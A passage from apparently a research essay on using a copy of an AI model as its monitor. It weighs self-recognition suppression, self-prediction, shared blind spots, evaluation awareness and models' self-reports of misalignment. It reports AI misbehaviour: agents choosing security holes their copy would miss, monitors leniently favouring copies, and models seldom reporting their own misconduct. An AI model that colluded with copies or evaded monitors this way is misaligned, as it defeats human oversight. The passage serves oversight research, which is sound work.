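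With the exact questions, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own particular tendencies. The frontier models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a small improvement.

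A monitor that predicts attacks from what it would do itself might therefore do just as well, or even better, by predicting what any capable AI would do. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models gave rates 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for descriptions of themselves than for descriptions of AI agents in general. If a monitor carries this flattering bias into its reviews, recognizing the agent as a copy of itself could make it less suspicious.

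The results for agents are the least certain. The models saw only the opening of each agentic scenario, and a long interaction is hard to predict from its opening. On the scenarios closest to an attack, where an agent may sabotage or deceive the people it works for, neither questions about the model itself nor questions about AI agents in general did consistently better. The correlations were 0.18 for the model itself and 0.27 for agents in general when the models saw the exact material, and 0.19 and 0.10 when they saw only a description.

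There is also evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

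gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A model's own explanation helped predictors more than an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families and was statistically significant in each. This suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide. But if a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, even a 4.3-point difference, applied to the remaining 30%, adds only about 1.3 points of accuracy. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations also misled all five predictors.

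These findings are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. Binder and colleagues trained models extensively, then asked them for a simple property of one short answer. Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind one decision, and Blandfort and Pawar asked how behaviour varies across many situations. A monitor reviewing a specific program needs something in between, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can predict its own attacks. Today's monitors probably get at most a small advantage from predicting themselves, but it could grow if developers train models to do so.

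The agent being monitored can also use self-prediction. If it suspects its monitor is a copy, it can predict which security holes it would miss as the monitor and pick one of those. The better it predicts itself, the more likely the monitor is to miss the hole. So even if copies are unusually good at predicting each other, it isn't obvious that the monitor benefits more than the agent.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

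The main argument against the home advantage is that a copy shares the agent's blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

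Suppose two monitors each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. A κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance. For questions with more than two answers, the full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

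Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

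The researchers compare this to an interviewer who favours candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key marks the answers it agrees with as correct, and similar models share more wrong answers. In either case, the bias extends to models that aren't copies, so removing a monitor's ability to recognise its own text would probably leave most of the bias in place.

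Using a different model as the monitor is an incomplete remedy, because different models also make many of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differ only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same collection. Choosing a judge from another model family didn't reliably make the errors more independent.

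These correlations show roughly what a developer gains from a different model. If two monitors each miss a share m of attacks and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 20%, two independent monitors would both miss the same 4% of attacks. At a correlation of 0.24, this would rise to about 8%, and at 0.375 to about 10%. A different model would help, but it would be far from an independent check. Similarly, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that combining two filters for harmful requests barely improved detection at the same rate of false alarms. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a different kind of grading model.

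Some figures overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so the errors would be correlated even if the models had nothing else in common.

Khullar and colleagues provide the clearest direct comparison of a copy and a different model as monitors. They had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's code patches. GPT-5 distinguished its working patches from its broken ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, but did worse when the conversation layout presented them as its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 still ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time when the layout presented the patches as Claude's.

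So the copy showed no advantage in a new conversation, and the other model did better when the review took place in the same conversation. Scores in the new conversation were too close to perfect to reveal a small advantage for either model. The faults were also ordinary bugs, which GPT-5 wasn't trying to get past a monitor. A shared blind spot hides an agent's honest mistake from both copies. A deliberate attack isn't hidden from the agent that carries it out, so a blind spot helps only if the agent can pick a method that its copy will overlook.

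### Crossing suppression with the watched model

To find out whether self-recognition helps or harms a monitor, a researcher could vary two things independently: whether the monitor's self-recognition is intact, and whether the agent is a copy or a different model of similar strength. Both agents would receive the same tasks and instructions to hide an attack in some of their solutions. Both versions of the monitor would review all of the solutions, and the researcher would set their thresholds so that they raised the same share of false alarms. The quantity of interest is

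effect = (change in detection of the copy's attacks) − (change in detection of the other model's attacks)

where each change is the detection rate with suppression minus the rate without it. The subtraction removes any effect that the intervention has on the monitor in general.

| Copy's attacks | Other model's attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches more | No change | Recognition was making the monitor lenient |
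| Monitor catches fewer | No change | The monitor was using its knowledge of the author to find attacks |
| Monitor catches fewer | Equally large fall | The intervention damaged the monitor in general |
| No change | No change | Recognition has neither effect, or the two cancel out |

The last row is a problem because suppression could make the monitor 10 points better at catching the copy by removing leniency and 10 points worse by removing useful knowledge, and the two effects would cancel out. To separate them, the researcher could ask the monitor where an attack is likely to be before it reads the solution, then compare its guesses with where the copy hides its attacks. If the guesses are as good as they were before suppression, the monitor can still predict itself.

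The researcher could also tell the suppressed monitor who wrote each solution. If the monitor then catches more of the copy's attacks, it had lost only the knowledge of who the author was and could still use that knowledge when given it. If being told makes no difference and the monitor's guesses have got worse, the suppression has probably damaged its ability to predict its own behavior.

The experiment would need about 1,340 attacks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 7 percentage points, assuming the monitor catches about 70% of attacks in every condition and each condition uses separate attacks. Showing the same attacks to both versions of the monitor should reduce this number considerably. A third monitor, from an unrelated model family, should also review the attacks to check that the copy's aren't simply harder to find than the other model's.

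### What a monitor has to know about its situation

A developer might worry that a monitor without self-recognition would also lose track of what it is and what it is supposed to do. The standard set of tests in this area is the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), which Binder and colleagues describe as measuring a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances across several tasks. After their training, performance improved only on the task of predicting the model's own next token, so the tasks don't all seem to test one underlying skill.

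A monitor has to know that it is reviewing an AI agent's work, which actions the agent has permission to take, and who will act on its report. It also helps to know what AI agents tend to do wrong, and a monitor that knows its own limits can hand off a case when it isn't sure. None of this knowledge depends on whether a copy of the monitor wrote the work. Recognising its own text is useful to a monitor mainly for detecting forged messages inserted into its side of a conversation.

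A monitor also doesn't need to know whether a case is a test, and its developer would rather it didn't. Some evidence suggests that this part of situational awareness can be suppressed without first removing self-recognition. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a program uses) to its Python code when it thought it was being tested. When they steered the model's activations, it wrote code during tests as it would in real use. They derived the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so a developer might be able to build one without knowing exactly how a model behaves differently in tests.

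Steering a monitor against the belief that it is in a test could be a more direct way to get the main benefit of suppression, which is to keep a colluding monitor from telling a copy's real work from planted examples. It would target that judgement whatever cue the monitor used. However, Hua and colleagues worked with a harmless habit they had created themselves. A monitor that had reasons to behave well only in tests might be harder to steer, and it might still favour a copy when it believed it was in real use.

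### Reporting its own misalignment

Developers may also want a monitor to tell them if something has gone wrong with it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models can do this. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code, both of which can cause emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers or secure code to repair them.

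At each stage, they gave a model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and scored the worst of its ten responses to each. They also asked the model to assess itself. It had to choose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", rate itself on two kinds of scale, and answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and another if it was harmful. The prompts contained no examples of the model's own misbehaviour. All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful:

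| Training data | Measured harm: after bad data → after repair | Self-assessed harm: after bad data → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.23 |

The original models' measured harm averaged 0.07. Across all 15 versions of the models, measured and self-assessed harm had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the models' descriptions of themselves were informative about how they behaved.

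The models' self-assessments were least reliable after the repair, when a developer would most want to trust them. The trivia models' measured harm had fallen by less than half, but the harm they reported in themselves had fallen by more than three-quarters. The smaller models in particular described themselves as much improved while still giving harmful answers. A developer who relied on these self-assessments would have stopped the repair too early.

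Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not be examining their own behaviour. Training on bad data may teach a model to play a harmful character, which would describe itself as harmful. This would also explain why the results don't contradict those of Blandfort and Pawar. A model could know roughly what sort of character it is playing without being able to say in which situations it would misbehave.

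If so, suppressing self-recognition might leave these reports unaffected, because a model can describe its own character without recognising any text, but much depends on the method. A monitor trained to decline questions about authorship could learn more broadly to decline questions about itself, including whether it is harmful. Identity-confusion training worsened misalignment in two of the models that Tagade and colleagues tested, and it might also make a model's self-description less stable.

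Nobody appears to have tested whether suppressing self-recognition makes a model worse at judging its own harmfulness. A researcher could suppress self-recognition in some models, leave others unchanged, train all of them on wrong trivia answers, and check whether self-assessed harm still rises with measured harm. Self-assessment alone would not be enough, because a suppressed monitor that reported less harm might be better behaved or just less critical of itself. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies models that invent facts about their users, reports that models ranked their own claims by doubtfulness fairly well, but that the models that reported the most problems tended to have the fewest.

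The value of such reports also depends on whether a model volunteers them. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four reasoning models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to a human or an AI monitor. When using the tools was optional, the models reported themselves in only about 16% of the cases that called for it. They never reported the most serious misbehaviour, even under more pressure to use the tools, and they tended to choose the monitor they considered least strict. A developer who suppresses self-recognition therefore puts at risk a signal that works fairly well when someone asks for it but poorly when the model has to volunteer it.

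### Whether suppression teaches a monitor to say false things

Training a monitor to deny that it wrote its own text rewards it for making false statements, when its job is to make true ones. This objection would be minor if the effect stayed confined to authorship, but the trivia results of Vaugrante and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would. Training on 800 wrong answers to harmless questions made GPT-4.1 broadly harmful, and the largest version was affected most, with a harm score of 0.80. A developer could easily use that many examples to suppress self-recognition.

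Training a model to falsely deny that it wrote a text might do less damage than training it to give false answers to trivia questions. Training a model to give answers it knows are wrong seems to teach it something about its own character. But many models are unsure whether they wrote a text, so a denial may seem modest or cautious to them. The danger should be greatest for models that recognise their own text well, and the developers of those models also have the most reason to suppress that recognition.

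Whether a monitor's denial of authorship is false also depends on what the question means. If a monitor reads code that a copy wrote in another session, "I didn't write this" is true in one sense, because the monitor and the agent are separate instances with no shared memory. A developer could train the monitor to give this answer without teaching it anything false. But a monitor that knew a copy had written the code could truthfully give the same answer, so the training wouldn't suppress recognition. To target recognition, the developer has to ask whether the *same model* wrote the code, and denying that would be false.

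A common reply is that the monitor could learn to decline instead. It could honestly say "I don't comment on who wrote the work I review" even when "I can't tell who wrote this" would be false. But declining also prevents an overseer from finding out what the monitor believes about the author, which would help a monitor that secretly favours copies of itself hide its bias. A developer could limit the damage by training the monitor to decline during reviews but answer when its overseer asks directly. That would keep the monitor honest, but the developer would have to accept openly that it still recognises its own text.

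Training the monitor to judge all authors by the same standard is better than suppressing its self-recognition. The training examples would not have to mention authorship, so none would have to make a false claim about it. The monitor could still say that it recognises a text as its own, and its overseer could then compare that statement with the verdict.

Steering and erasure don't train the monitor on anything, so they avoid the usual form of this objection, but they can still lead it to make false statements. If an intervention removes the information about who wrote a text, a monitor that denies writing its copy's text is merely mistaken, and it could learn to say that it doesn't know. If the information remains and the intervention changes only the answer, the monitor says something false while the evidence against it is still available elsewhere in its activations.

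The honesty objection is therefore a good reason not to train a monitor on denials or random labels, at least until someone has measured how far the damage spreads. It is a much weaker objection to suppression in general, because a developer can pursue fair verdicts without putting false statements in the training data.
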